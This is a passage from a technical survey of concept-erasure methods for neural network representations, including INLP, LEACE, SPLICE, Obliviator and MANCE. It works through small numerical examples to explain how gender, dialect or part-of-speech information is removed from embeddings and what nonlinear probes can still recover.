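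*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) generalizes RLACE's game. It presents a method that can handle several concepts and task features at once, and shows that this method has the same objective as RLACE when restricted to a single concept and the kind of projection RLACE uses.

### When the probe uses the task

INLP and RLACE both rely on a classifier to locate the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that such a classifier will often use features that belong to the task. Sometimes those features improve its accuracy. If most nurses in the data are women, for example, knowing that someone is a nurse helps in guessing that person's gender. Kumar and colleagues proved that the classifier can use task features even when they don't improve its accuracy.

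Suppose the first number in a vector records profession (positive for nurses, negative for surgeons) and the second records gender (positive for women, negative for men):

| Person | Original vector | After projecting out (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The second number alone identifies everyone's gender, but a boundary based only on it passes within a distance of 1 of the female nurse and the male surgeon. A support vector machine can leave a wider gap by tilting the boundary. With the weights (1, 1), all four people are 1.41 from the boundary. The tilt helps because profession and gender agree for the two people nearest the original boundary. The proof needs the correlation to hold only for the people nearest that boundary.

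Before the projection, a profession classifier that uses only the first number was perfect, and it never used gender. After one round of INLP, it gives the female nurse and the male surgeon the same score, zero. For the other two people, the first number is −2 for the woman and 2 for the man, so the average woman still differs from the average man. The projection has damaged the information about profession without hiding gender, and a second round would delete the rest. More generally, Kumar and colleagues show that the projected vectors keep shrinking as long as new rounds find new directions, and can end up at zero.

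Their experiments used a sanity check. They trained a task classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so that it could not learn to rely on the concept, then froze it and ran INLP. A good removal method should not change this classifier's performance. In one dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever the task and concept labels were correlated, accuracy eventually fell to the level of random guessing. In two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%.

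Stopping INLP early to preserve task accuracy can leave the classifier more dependent on the concept. On an artificial dataset whose task and concept labels agreed in 80% of cases, task accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. At that point, changing the concept in the input text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the first round, because INLP had mixed the concept into the features that the classifier used.

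The result also weakens *amnesic probing*, a popular method for studying networks. The method removes a concept with INLP and treats a drop in task performance as evidence that the model was using the concept, but Kumar and colleagues' classifiers got worse without having used it.

These collapses probably overstate the damage in normal use, because the task classifier stayed frozen while the vectors changed. The original INLP paper retrained the last layer, and its occupation classifier lost under six points of accuracy after 300 rounds. Still, the paper's own experiment with tweets fits the critique. When race and sentiment were unrelated, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones came from Black authors, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Some of that 84% presumably came from using race as a shortcut, which INLP is meant to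 prevent. But 67% is well below the 76% the classifier achieved when race and sentiment were unrelated.

### Keeping the task while removing the concept

Part of the dispute is about what counts as success. Kumar and colleagues want to remove the features that the concept itself causes and keep the task features, even if those still help predict the concept. INLP and RLACE are meant to make gender linearly unreadable, whatever the cause. When the labels are correlated, one edit can't fully satisfy both goals. Suppose 80% of the women in the example are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons. The average woman is then (0.6, 1.4) and the average man (−0.6, −1.4). Hiding gender from every linear classifier means making these averages equal. Because they differ partly along the profession axis, the edit has to change the profession features too, even with a better probe.

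Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) share Kumar's aim in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. Their method fits a concept classifier and a task classifier together, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. In the table above, tilting the gender weights towards (1, 1) would force the profession weights towards (1, −1), which would give the female nurse and the male surgeon a score of zero. This would increase the task classifier's loss, so fitting the two together keeps the gender weights from tilting. The method repeats this to find further directions, uses statistical tests to decide when to stop, and projects out only the concept's directions. It assumes that concept and task information, or at least enough of each, lie in perpendicular directions.

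However, the concept may still be readable from whatever the method protects. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, say that this method and several similar ones lose *linear guardedness*, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess. Their own method, SPLICE, keeps that guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label exactly. This is possible only if the directions that covary with the task are separate from those that covary with the concept, though they need not be perpendicular.

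If the four people in the table are equally common, the average woman and the average man differ only in the second number. An ordinary projection would set that number to zero, turning (a, b) into (a, 0). But the average nurse is (1, −1) and the average surgeon is (−1, 1), so this would erase part of the difference between the professions. SPLICE instead turns (a, b) into (a, −a). This makes the average woman and the average man equal and leaves the average nurse and the average surgeon unchanged.

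Both edits keep a and discard b, so a linear classifier trained afterwards has the same information to work with. Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes identical predictions after either one. SPLICE has an advantage when there is such a penalty, or when the later layers stay frozen, as they usually do in a large language model. A frozen layer's weights are still tuned to a certain value in the second number, and SPLICE supplies that value for the average nurse and surgeon.

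## The smallest edit that defeats every linear classifier (LEACE)

INLP and RLACE train classifiers to find what to remove, and researchers must train more classifiers to check whether the removal is complete. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the search with a formula that needs only means and covariances. The formula follows from a proof about which representations prevent linear classifiers from predicting the concept.

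### Linear guardedness

A representation X *linearly guards* a concept Z if no linear predictor w·x + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores never exceeds the average of the losses at those scores. Squared error and the losses used in logistic regression and support vector machines are all convex, so the definition covers the usual ways of training a linear classifier.

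The central theorem is that X linearly guards Z exactly when every group has the same mean. Suppose the means are equal, and take any linear predictor:

1. Its average score in a group is w·(group mean) + b, which is the same number c for every group.
2. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a group is at least the loss from giving everyone in that group the score c.
3. The predictor therefore does no better than guessing c for everyone, and so no better than the best constant guess.

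Now suppose the means of two groups differ. Write μ for the overall mean of X, Σ for its covariance matrix and σ for the covariance between X and the label, which is 0 or 1. Under squared error, the best constant guess is p, the share of examples in group 1. Change this guess slightly, to p + ε σ·(x − μ), and the expected error changes by

−2ε‖σ‖² + ε² σᵀΣσ.

For a small positive ε, the first term outweighs the second, so the new predictor beats the constant unless σ is zero. EleutherAI's blog post *Oracle LEACE* shows that σ = p(1 − p)δ, where δ is the difference between the group means. So σ is zero only when the means are equal, and an eraser only has to make the covariance between the edited representation and the label zero. With more than two groups, the same argument applies to each group compared with the rest.

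The guarantee has a small gap because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a single number takes the values −1, −1 and 2 in one group and 1, 1 and −2 in the other. Both means are zero, so the number linearly guards the group. Yet the rule "below zero means the first group" gets four of the six right. Logistic regression would not find that rule, because a constant guess gives it the lowest loss, but someone who tried every cut-off would. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make the same point about AUC, a measure of ranking that can also differ from chance when the means are equal.

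The theorem also concerns the dataset as a whole, so gender can still be readable within a single occupation.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many edits make the group means equal. Replacing every vector with zeros does it, and as Holstege and colleagues note, linear guardedness alone does not determine which edit to use. *LEACE* considers all affine edits, which multiply x by a matrix and add a constant, and picks the one with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖². For a two-valued concept, the calculation has three steps:

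1. *Whiten.* Compute y = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). The numbers in y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. Their covariance with the label is u = Σ^(−1/2)σ.
2. *Project.* Subtract the part of y along u, which leaves y − u(u·y)/(u·u).
3. *Unwhiten.* Multiply by Σ^(1/2) and add μ back.

Written out in terms of x, the three steps give

r(x) = x − σ (σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ).

With k groups, u becomes a matrix with one column per group, and the second step removes the subspace that the columns span, which has at most k − 1 dimensions. If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.

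For the four points used earlier, μ is zero, σ is (0.5, 0) and Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). This makes Σ⁻¹σ equal to (0.5, −0.5) and σᵀΣ⁻¹σ equal to 0.25. The edit subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first number and leaves the second alone, so (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂, x₂):

| Group | Original | Orthogonal projection along the mean difference | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 1 | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
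| 0 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 0 | (−3, −2) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Mean squared change | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Both edits make the groups identical. INLP needed two rounds on these points and turned every vector into (0, 0), a mean squared change of 9.

The LEACE formula uses both gender directions, (1, 0) and (1, −1). LEACE measures how far a vector leans towards group 1 along Σ⁻¹σ, the direction of the best linear classifier here, and then moves the vector along σ, the direction of the mean difference. INLP uses the direction of the classifier's weights for both steps, which is why its first round left the means apart.

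### Why the best projection is oblique

An orthogonal projection moves each vector at right angles to the space it keeps, while an *oblique* projection moves it at some other angle. In the example, LEACE keeps the line on which both numbers are equal and moves every vector horizontally, at 45 degrees to that line.

The slanted projection moves points less than the orthogonal one because the two numbers are correlated. Both projections have to remove the first number's covariance with gender, and the orthogonal projection does this by setting x₁ to zero. LEACE instead replaces x₁ with its best linear estimate from the second number, which is x₂ itself. This works because x₂ has no covariance with gender, and the remaining error is 1 instead of 5.

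This reasoning also gives a short proof that no affine edit does better. Let s(x) = σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), which is the least-squares linear prediction of the label, up to a constant. Any linear function of x has the same covariance with s as with the label, so an edited coordinate is uncorrelated with the label exactly when it is uncorrelated with s. Subtracting the part of a coordinate that s predicts linearly gives the closest such replacement, and this is the LEACE formula. Each coordinate gets its own best replacement, so the edit stays optimal even if changes to some coordinates matter more than changes to others.

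Replacing the zero with x₂ adds no information, since (x₂, x₂) and (0, x₂) both depend only on x₂. As with SPLICE, the benefit appears mainly when later layers stay frozen.

Each of the four vectors in the example has the form (s + n, n), where s is 1 or −1 depending on the group and n is an unrelated number, 2 or −2. If the network stored (s, n) instead, the information would be the same, but INLP would finish in one round. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove that this kind of mixing increases the number of rounds from one to two for a version of iterative projection that uses least-squares probes. With the exact covariance, LEACE gives the same result as unmixing the numbers, deleting s and mixing them again.

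The effect also appears in a real network. Jin and colleagues took vectors from a video model, V-JEPA2, and mixed their 1,024 features in exactly reversible ways. After ten rounds of projection, a newly trained probe for whether a hand is touching an object had an average AUC of 0.665 with the original features and 0.776 with the mixed ones. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many directions a concept occupies.

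### Part of speech: 17 dimensions or 360

In the BERT experiment in *LEACE*, erasing part of speech with LEACE reduced the rank of the representations (the number of independent directions in which they vary) by 17, the number of dimensions the group means spanned. INLP reduced the rank by 360.

In amnesic probing, a drop in performance after INLP could come from losing any of the 343 extra dimensions, whatever they encoded. LEACE is a cleaner test, though it still removes anything else that lies along the directions separating the parts of speech.

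### Concept scrubbing

Editing a single layer may not keep a concept out of a language model. Each layer combines information from neighbouring words, so a later layer can work out from the context that a word is a verb. *Concept scrubbing* therefore applies an eraser at every layer, in sequence:

1. Run labeled text up to the input of the first layer, fit LEACE there and edit the vectors.
2. Pass the edited vectors through that layer.
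3. Fit a new eraser on the output, edit it, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the next layer's input, so an eraser fitted on the unedited model's vectors would equalise the wrong class means.

*LEACE* reports scrubbing part of speech from seven models in the LLaMA and Pythia families, using about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and as many to test them. A tagging program supplied the labels. One control deleted random directions, as many as the concept occupied. Another used SAL (spectral attribute removal), which finds the directions in which the group means differ, as LEACE does, but projects them out orthogonally. The scores below are in bits per byte of text, and lower is better:

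| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had little effect, while both forms of scrubbing did severe damage. *LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information in linear form, and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance. The second conclusion is convincing because SAL did more damage to every model while removing the same number of dimensions. But the oblique projection may not explain the whole gap, because this version of SAL also doesn't restore the overall mean after projecting.

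LEACE probably exaggerates the reliance too. The scrubbed Pythia 12B scored worse than guessing each token by its overall frequency, with no context (last column). Losing part of speech should not make a model worse than one that ignores every preceding word, so some of the damage must have another cause, most likely that the later layers received vectors unlike any in training. The random control doesn't rule this out, because directions that separate nouns from verbs probably carry much more of the vectors' variance than random ones do. A fairer comparison would use random directions matched for variance, which Jin and colleagues include among the controls in their own study.

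An oblique projection can also move a vector further from the mean, as when LEACE turned (1, 2) into (2, 2), whereas an orthogonal projection never does. Applying LEACE at dozens of layers might therefore make the vectors grow until the model breaks down. Blending in enough of the orthogonal projection stops the growth. Both projections bring the covariance with the label to zero, so a weighted average of them does too.

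### How many examples the eraser needs

LEACE makes the class means exactly equal only on the data used to fit it. A fully trained logistic probe will score exactly at chance on that data, no matter how few examples it has, so its score is not evidence that the erasure works on new data. Jin and colleagues call this result an algebraic sanity check. Testing the erasure on new data requires three separate sets of examples: one to fit the eraser, one to train the probe and one to score the probe.

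They ran such a test on artificial vectors of 1,024 independent random numbers, with the label set by the sign of the first. Removing that one number would erase the concept completely. Instead, they estimated the mean difference between the two classes from a sample, projected it out, and trained a fresh probe on 2,000 new vectors. The probe's AUC was 0.881 when the estimate used 100 examples and 0.572 when it used 8,000.

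Much of this comes from error in the estimated direction. The true mean difference has a length of about 1.6. With 50 examples per group, the sampling errors in the other 1,023 numbers have a combined length of about 6.4, so the estimated direction is about 76 degrees off and the projection misses most of the concept. With 4,000 per group, the combined length of the errors falls to about 0.7 and the angle to 24 degrees.

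LEACE has the same problem on real vectors. Jin and colleagues applied it to V-JEPA2's representations of video frames to erase information about whether a hand had just touched something. A new probe's AUC was 0.927 when LEACE was fitted on 100 examples and 0.626 when it was fitted on 4,000. An earlier test on the unedited vectors had given 0.944, so fitting LEACE on 100 examples barely lowered the AUC.

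Memory rarely limits how much data LEACE can use. Its software package, *concept-erasure* on PyPI, keeps running totals for the covariances and updates them batch by batch, so users don't have to store all the vectors.

### Regularising the covariance

LEACE also needs Σ⁻¹, which is hard to estimate. The sample covariance has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. When there are only slightly more examples than dimensions, some directions appear to have almost no variance, and inverting the matrix gives them very large weights. The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, the covariance of uncorrelated features with equal variance. As scikit-learn's *Covariance estimation* explains, the Ledoit–Wolf method chooses the proportions to minimise the expected squared error of the estimate, and shrinkage should matter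 little when examples far outnumber features.

Shrinkage does not weaken the guarantee on the fitting data. If any positive-definite matrix replaces Σ⁻¹ in the formula, the covariance with the label is still zero, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. But shrinkage does make the edit larger. With full shrinkage, Σ is a multiple of the identity and LEACE becomes the orthogonal projection along the mean difference. Halfway to full shrinkage, the four points move from (x₁, x₂) to about (0.47x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 2.1, compared with 1 for LEACE without shrinkage and 5 for the orthogonal projection.

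### Which layer to edit

The guarantee is most useful just before a final linear layer, because nonlinear layers could recover information that a linear probe cannot. Scrubbing the concept from every layer makes this recovery harder but does not rule it out.

An eraser also depends on the layers before it staying fixed. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) trains a network to encode data for transmission while hiding a private attribute. If the encoder keeps training after LEACE is fitted, it can move the private information into directions that the eraser leaves unchanged. The paper therefore refits the eraser on recent vectors every five epochs (passes through the training data). It fits a separate eraser for each value of the task label, with very light shrinkage (a coefficient of 0.005).

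### Who has the labels, and when

LEACE requires concept labels only to fit the eraser, so a recruiter can fit it on a sample of biographies labeled by gender and then apply it to future applicants' biographies without knowing their gender.

Sometimes no labels are available even for fitting the eraser. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) tests erasers that estimate the unwanted directions from the structure of the data, for example by removing the top principal components. On SwiLTra, a trilingual collection, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.906 after one component was removed and 0.634 after two were. If the probe detects the three languages, this fits the k − 1 rule, which predicts that two directions must be removed. Grouping the documents into three clusters and erasing cluster membership matched LEACE with real labels, both giving an AUC of 0.577.

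Removing the second component also improved search, raising recall among the first ten results from 0.897 to 0.968. But on SCOTUS, another collection in the study, removing more directions never came close to what LEACE achieved with labels. Guessing the directions presumably works when the unwanted concept is among the strongest patterns in the data, and someone without labels can't easily check whether it is.

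At the other extreme, a researcher studying a model on labeled text knows the label of every example even when applying the eraser. *Oracle LEACE* uses this knowledge to make a smaller edit. For two groups the formula is

x − (Z − p)δ.

If the groups are equally common, oracle LEACE moves every vector towards the other group by half the difference between the group means. If we use only the first number of each of the four points, group 1 has 3 and −1, and group 0 has 1 and −3. Ordinary LEACE can then only set every number to zero, a mean squared change of 5. Oracle LEACE subtracts 1 in group 1 and adds 1 in group 0, which leaves 2 and −2 in both groups, a mean squared change of 1.

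EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* lies between the two. It drops the requirement that the edit be affine and replaces the label with the probability of the label given x. In the example, each number occurs in only one group, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the edit matches the oracle's without needing labels when it is applied. Real vectors require estimating those probabilities, perhaps with a neural network, and a poor estimate can leave the group means unequal.

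The oracle version's edit depends on the label, which is a serious drawback because the edit can add information about the label to the vector. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women's and men's biographies, and a word occurs in 75% of the women's and 25% of the men's. The representation is a single number, 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and guessing gender from it gives 75% accuracy. The mean difference is 0.5, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.25 for every woman and adds 0.25 for every man. Women now have the values −0.25 and 0.75, and men have 0.25 and 1.25. Both means are 0.5, as the theorem requires, but each value now belongs to only one gender, so a probe that looks the values up in a table is right every time.

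EleutherAI saw this in preliminary experiments, where deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes the same danger in a quadratic version of LEACE that applies a different transformation to each class of images. EleutherAI suggests using Oracle LEACE only on frozen models, which cannot learn the new pattern. Ordinary LEACE applies the same function to every vector regardless of its label, so it cannot add information about the concept, though it may leave plenty that a nonlinear probe can detect.

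## What nonlinear classifiers still recover, and methods that try to remove it

Equal group means stop every linear classifier, but a nonlinear one can still recover the group. Suppose a representation is a single number x, which is −2 or 2 in group 1 and −1 or 1 in group 0, with all four values equally common. Both group means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. But x² is always 4 in group 1 and 1 in group 0, so a probe that can square its input identifies the group every time.

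A logistic regression fitted to these values gives everyone a probability of 50%, as the theorem behind LEACE implies. The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, and a cut-off chosen by hand can still be more accurate. The rule "above 1.5 means group 1" is 75% accurate, since it is right for −1, 1 and 2 and wrong only for −2. Logistic regression doesn't produce this rule because its loss grows with the distance of a mistake from the boundary. The value −2 lies 3.5 below the cut-off, while 1 and 2 are on the correct side by only 0.5.

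### Information relative to a family of classifiers

*Mutual information* measures how much an ideal observer, who knows the full distribution of the data, learns about the group from x. With two equally common groups, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Here x removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

*V-information*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the ideal observer with the best member of a chosen family V of classifiers:

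I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

The first term is the lowest expected log loss of any constant guess, and the second is the lowest that a classifier in the family can reach when it sees x. The log loss is −log₂ of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct group. For the one-number example:

| Family of classifiers | Lowest log loss | V-information |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on x | 1 bit | 0 bits |
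| One cut-off, with a probability for each side | 0.69 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Logistic regression on x² | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the second row, everyone above 1.5 belongs to group 1. Three quarters of the people are below 1.5, and one in three of them belongs to group 1, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about each one's group.

Enlarging the family of classifiers can only raise the V-information, which never exceeds the mutual information. A probe's result is therefore a lower bound on the information about the concept that the representation contains. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) reports leakage as V-information, which it calls a strong lower bound. But a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of mutual information, so the choice of probe matters most when the result is zero.

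Several linear scores together can also reveal a person's group when no single score does. Suppose a linear classifier chooses among three occupations by taking the highest of the scores −x, 1.5 and x. Everyone in group 0 has x = −1 or 1 and gets the second occupation, while everyone in group 1 has x = −2 or 2 and gets the first or third. Another classifier can then identify the group every time from the predicted occupation alone.

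Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell studied this problem in 2023 for *log-linear* models, which turn linear scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does. A representation has *log-linear guardedness* if no such model predicts the concept better than a constant guess. They showed that a log-linear model with more than two classes can still recover the concept indirectly from such a representation. The biographies have 28 occupations, so even a linear occupation classifier may make predictions that depend on gender after LEACE.

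### Training against an adversary

One remedy is *adversarial training*, which trains the representation against a nonlinear probe. An encoder network produces the vectors while a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the concept from them. The encoder learns to produce vectors that are useful for the task but that keep the adversary from predicting the concept, ideally reducing its accuracy to chance.

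Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this approach on demographic attributes in text. A new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output recovered attributes that the adversary had failed to predict. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) cites this result as a reason not to treat an adversary's failure as proof that an attribute has been removed.

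The encoder is trained only to make the current adversary fail. In an extreme case, it could reverse the sign of every vector each time the adversary learned to separate the groups. This would make the adversary's predictions wrong without removing any information about the groups, so a classifier trained after the reversals stopped would recover all of it.

Later methods such as FaRM and KRaM have reduced the leakage but not eliminated it. These two spread out the vectors within each group so that the concept is harder to tell from their positions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared both with INLP, an adversarial method called AdS and a kernel method called kSAL. They trained several nonlinear probes and reported the accuracy of the best one. On biographies encoded by an unmodified BERT, the probe still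 predicted gender about 8 percentage points above guessing after the best earlier method was applied. When they fine-tuned BERT to predict occupations before erasure, the gap was 14 points.

### Erasing in a larger feature space

Another approach is to add the missing feature and then erase linearly. If we add x² to the one-number example, group 1 becomes (−2, 4) and (2, 4), and group 0 becomes (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The group means now differ, and LEACE equalises them by setting the second number to its overall average, 2.5. No linear classifier trained with a convex loss can predict the group from (x, 2.5). But x is unchanged, so a probe that squares it can still recover the group.

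Kernel methods do the same with many more features. A *kernel* is a function k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of two feature vectors, so an algorithm can use the features without computing them explicitly. The kernel xx′ + x²x′² corresponds to the features (x, x²), and the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), corresponds to infinitely many features.

KCE and kSAL are versions of RLACE and SAL that work in such a feature space. Akbari and colleagues object that both guard only against classifiers that are linear in the chosen features. A classifier that combines the features nonlinearly can still recover the concept, much as squaring x did above. The objection would not apply if the feature vectors were roughly Gaussian, because zero covariance would then imply independence, but neither method ensures that they are.

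### Matching whole distributions

To defeat every possible classifier, an eraser has to give the groups the same distribution. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far two groups are from this. It is the distance between their average feature vectors, and the kernel gives its square:

MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are independent draws from group 1, and b and b′ from group 0. With the kernel xx′, the formula gives the squared difference between the means, which is zero in the example. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, it gives about 0.50 + 0.57 − 0.62 = 0.45. The Gaussian kernel is *characteristic*, which means that an MMD of exactly zero implies identical distributions (*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*).

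In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for an orthogonal projection that minimises MMD² between the groups. Their method, LEOPARD, uses gradient descent to choose the directions to keep, then replaces the result with the nearest exact projection. If the concept has more than two values, it sums MMD² over all pairs of groups. The user decides how many directions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of the other information.

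Minimising MMD doesn't explicitly force the class means to be equal, so a linear classifier might still recover the concept. A second version of LEOPARD therefore applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first.

A projection preserves the geometry of the directions it keeps, and nobody can undo it. But it can only delete whole directions, so in the one-number example it would delete everything. A nonlinear eraser could instead map −2 to −1 and 2 to 1, which makes the groups identical and preserves the sign of x.

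### Obliviator

Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, edits vectors with a neural network, so it can transform the space nonlinearly as well as delete directions. It minimises the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), the sum of the squared singular values of the cross-covariance between features of the vector and features of the label. With characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the label are independent. For a concept with two values, HSIC is a constant multiple of MMD², so Obliviator and LEOPARD have the same target but allow different edits.

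Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train an encoder that lowers the HSIC between its output and gender. At the same time, keep the HSIC high between the output and the original vectors, the encoder's own input and, if available, the occupation labels.
2. Find nonlinear functions of the output that covary strongly with the information to be kept but have no covariance with the gender features. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

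The first step uses the original vectors even when occupation labels are available, because HSIC adds up many patterns of dependence into one number and training tends to lose the weak ones. A pattern that is weak when measured against the occupation labels may be stronger when measured against the original vectors.

In tests by Akbari and colleagues, Obliviator brought the strongest probe close to chance accuracy on all three datasets, one of biographies and two of tweets. On biographies encoded by DeepSeek-LLM-7B, with occupation labels available during erasure, it did so with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy. They infer that the trade-off between erasing gender and keeping occupation depends more on how a particular model arranges its information than on a necessary link between the two. That is plausible, but an encoder trained with occupation labels can keep occupation at the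 expense of everything else, so high occupation accuracy is weak evidence that the other information in the vector was preserved.

The guarantee also requires an HSIC of exactly zero, and a value close to zero can be misleading. Dividing the four values in the example by 10 reduces MMD² with σ = 1 from 0.45 to about 0.00065, but the group is as easy to calculate from x as before. Simai and colleagues prove that shrinking a representation can bring its HSIC as close to zero as desired while its mutual information stays the same. Their own method scales every vector to length one before measuring HSIC.

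### Editing along the data

Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from its input, so a user may be unable to put the edited vector back into the network it came from. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, raise this problem and propose a method that keeps the dimensions as they are. They start from the hypothesis that the vectors a network produces for natural inputs lie near a thin, curved surface within the full space. An edit that leaves this surface would damage other information, so MANCE tries to move each vector along it:

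1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, and find the direction in which a small change to x would change the probe's output fastest. The method retrains the probe from scratch every eight rounds.
2. Take the nearest neighbours of x among the unedited vectors, and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these, with more weight on those in which the neighbours vary more. Scale the result to a vector u of length one.
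4. Replace x with x − λ(x·u)u, where λ is small enough to keep the move within a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies two linear edits, LEACE and one that removes the directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. The second edit would detect the problem in the one-number example, where the variances are 4 and 1, but could solve it only by deleting the number.

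Avitan and colleagues tested their methods in 119 settings, covering 13 language models and 40 attributes of face images. They report that MANCE++ erases more than Obliviator under the same limit on damage to other concepts. But MANCE, like INLP, gets its directions from trained probes, so it is not guaranteed to stop a classifier that uses a different kind of pattern.

### How much can survive perfect erasure

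Replacing every vector with random noise erases any concept perfectly, along with everything else. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* asks how much information an edited vector X′ can keep about the original X if it contains none about the concept Z. The limit is H(X | Z), the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows the concept. The proof starts from an identity:

I(X′; X) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X | Z) − I(X′; Z | X)

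The first term on the right is zero because the erasure is perfect. The last term is zero because the eraser uses X but not the label, so X′ adds no information about Z beyond what X provides. The remaining term is at most H(X | Z).

In the one-number example, X has four equally likely values, so it contains 2 bits. Two values remain possible once the group is known, so H(X | Z) is 1 bit. A perfect eraser can therefore keep at most 1 bit, and mapping −2 to −1 and 2 to 1 keeps exactly that. The paper also shows that if an imperfect eraser keeps more than H(X | Z), the edited vector must leak at least the excess about the concept. Keeping 1.5 bits here would leak at least half a bit about the group.

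The paper makes stronger assumptions to reach the limit than to prove it. It assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors, that no vector occurs in both groups, and that both groups have the same list of probabilities. For example, if one group has two vectors with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so must the other. The eraser can then pair each vector in one group with an equally likely vector in the other and map both to the same output.

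If the probabilities don't match, the eraser can still erase the concept perfectly by mapping some values to randomly chosen outputs, but it then loses more information than the limit requires. How to choose the best common distribution in this case is an open question.

The assumptions are harder to meet with real vectors, because researchers have to estimate the distributions from samples in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The paper used such estimates to erase gender from GloVe vectors and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments. Its method left less of the concept recoverable than the earlier methods it tested, and preserved about as much of the original vectors as the nonlinear ones among them. The probe used to measure recovery was scikit-learn's default network, with one hidden layer of 100 units. Simai and colleagues warn that such a weak probe underestimates leakage.

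The limit also gives every bit equal weight. Suppose the data consist of a female nurse, a male nurse, a female surgeon and a male surgeon, all equally common. Pairing the two nurses and the two surgeons erases gender and keeps 1 bit, the occupation. Pairing the female nurse with the male surgeon, and the male nurse with the female surgeon, also erases gender and keeps 1 bit, but the edited vector contains no information about occupation. When all values are equally likely, the paper's recipe allows either pairing, so a method can reach the theoretical limit and still be useless for predicting occupation.

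When the task and the concept are correlated, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are happy. A classifier whose predictions are independent of dialect labels the same share q of each group as happy. Its error rate is at least |0.8 − q| in the first group and |0.2 − q| in the second. These add up to at least 0.6, so the average error is at least 30% and accuracy cannot exceed 70%.

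Akbari and colleagues found that skewing a dataset of tweets in this way worsened Obliviator's trade-off, which they attribute to biased estimates of HSIC. Biased estimates may have contributed, but the ceiling would lower accuracy on such data even if the estimates were perfect.

### Giving the concept to a decoder

Simai and colleagues designed their method to reach the same limit without estimating the distributions. They train an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns a vector into a code and a decoder tries to reconstruct the vector from it. In their version the decoder also receives the concept label. The training minimises

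reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(code, Z).

The decoder receives the gender label, so the code doesn't need to contain gender. In the one-number example, the code could be the sign of x. The decoder would reconstruct every value exactly by multiplying the code by 2 for group 1 and by 1 for group 0. After training, the code replaces the original representation.

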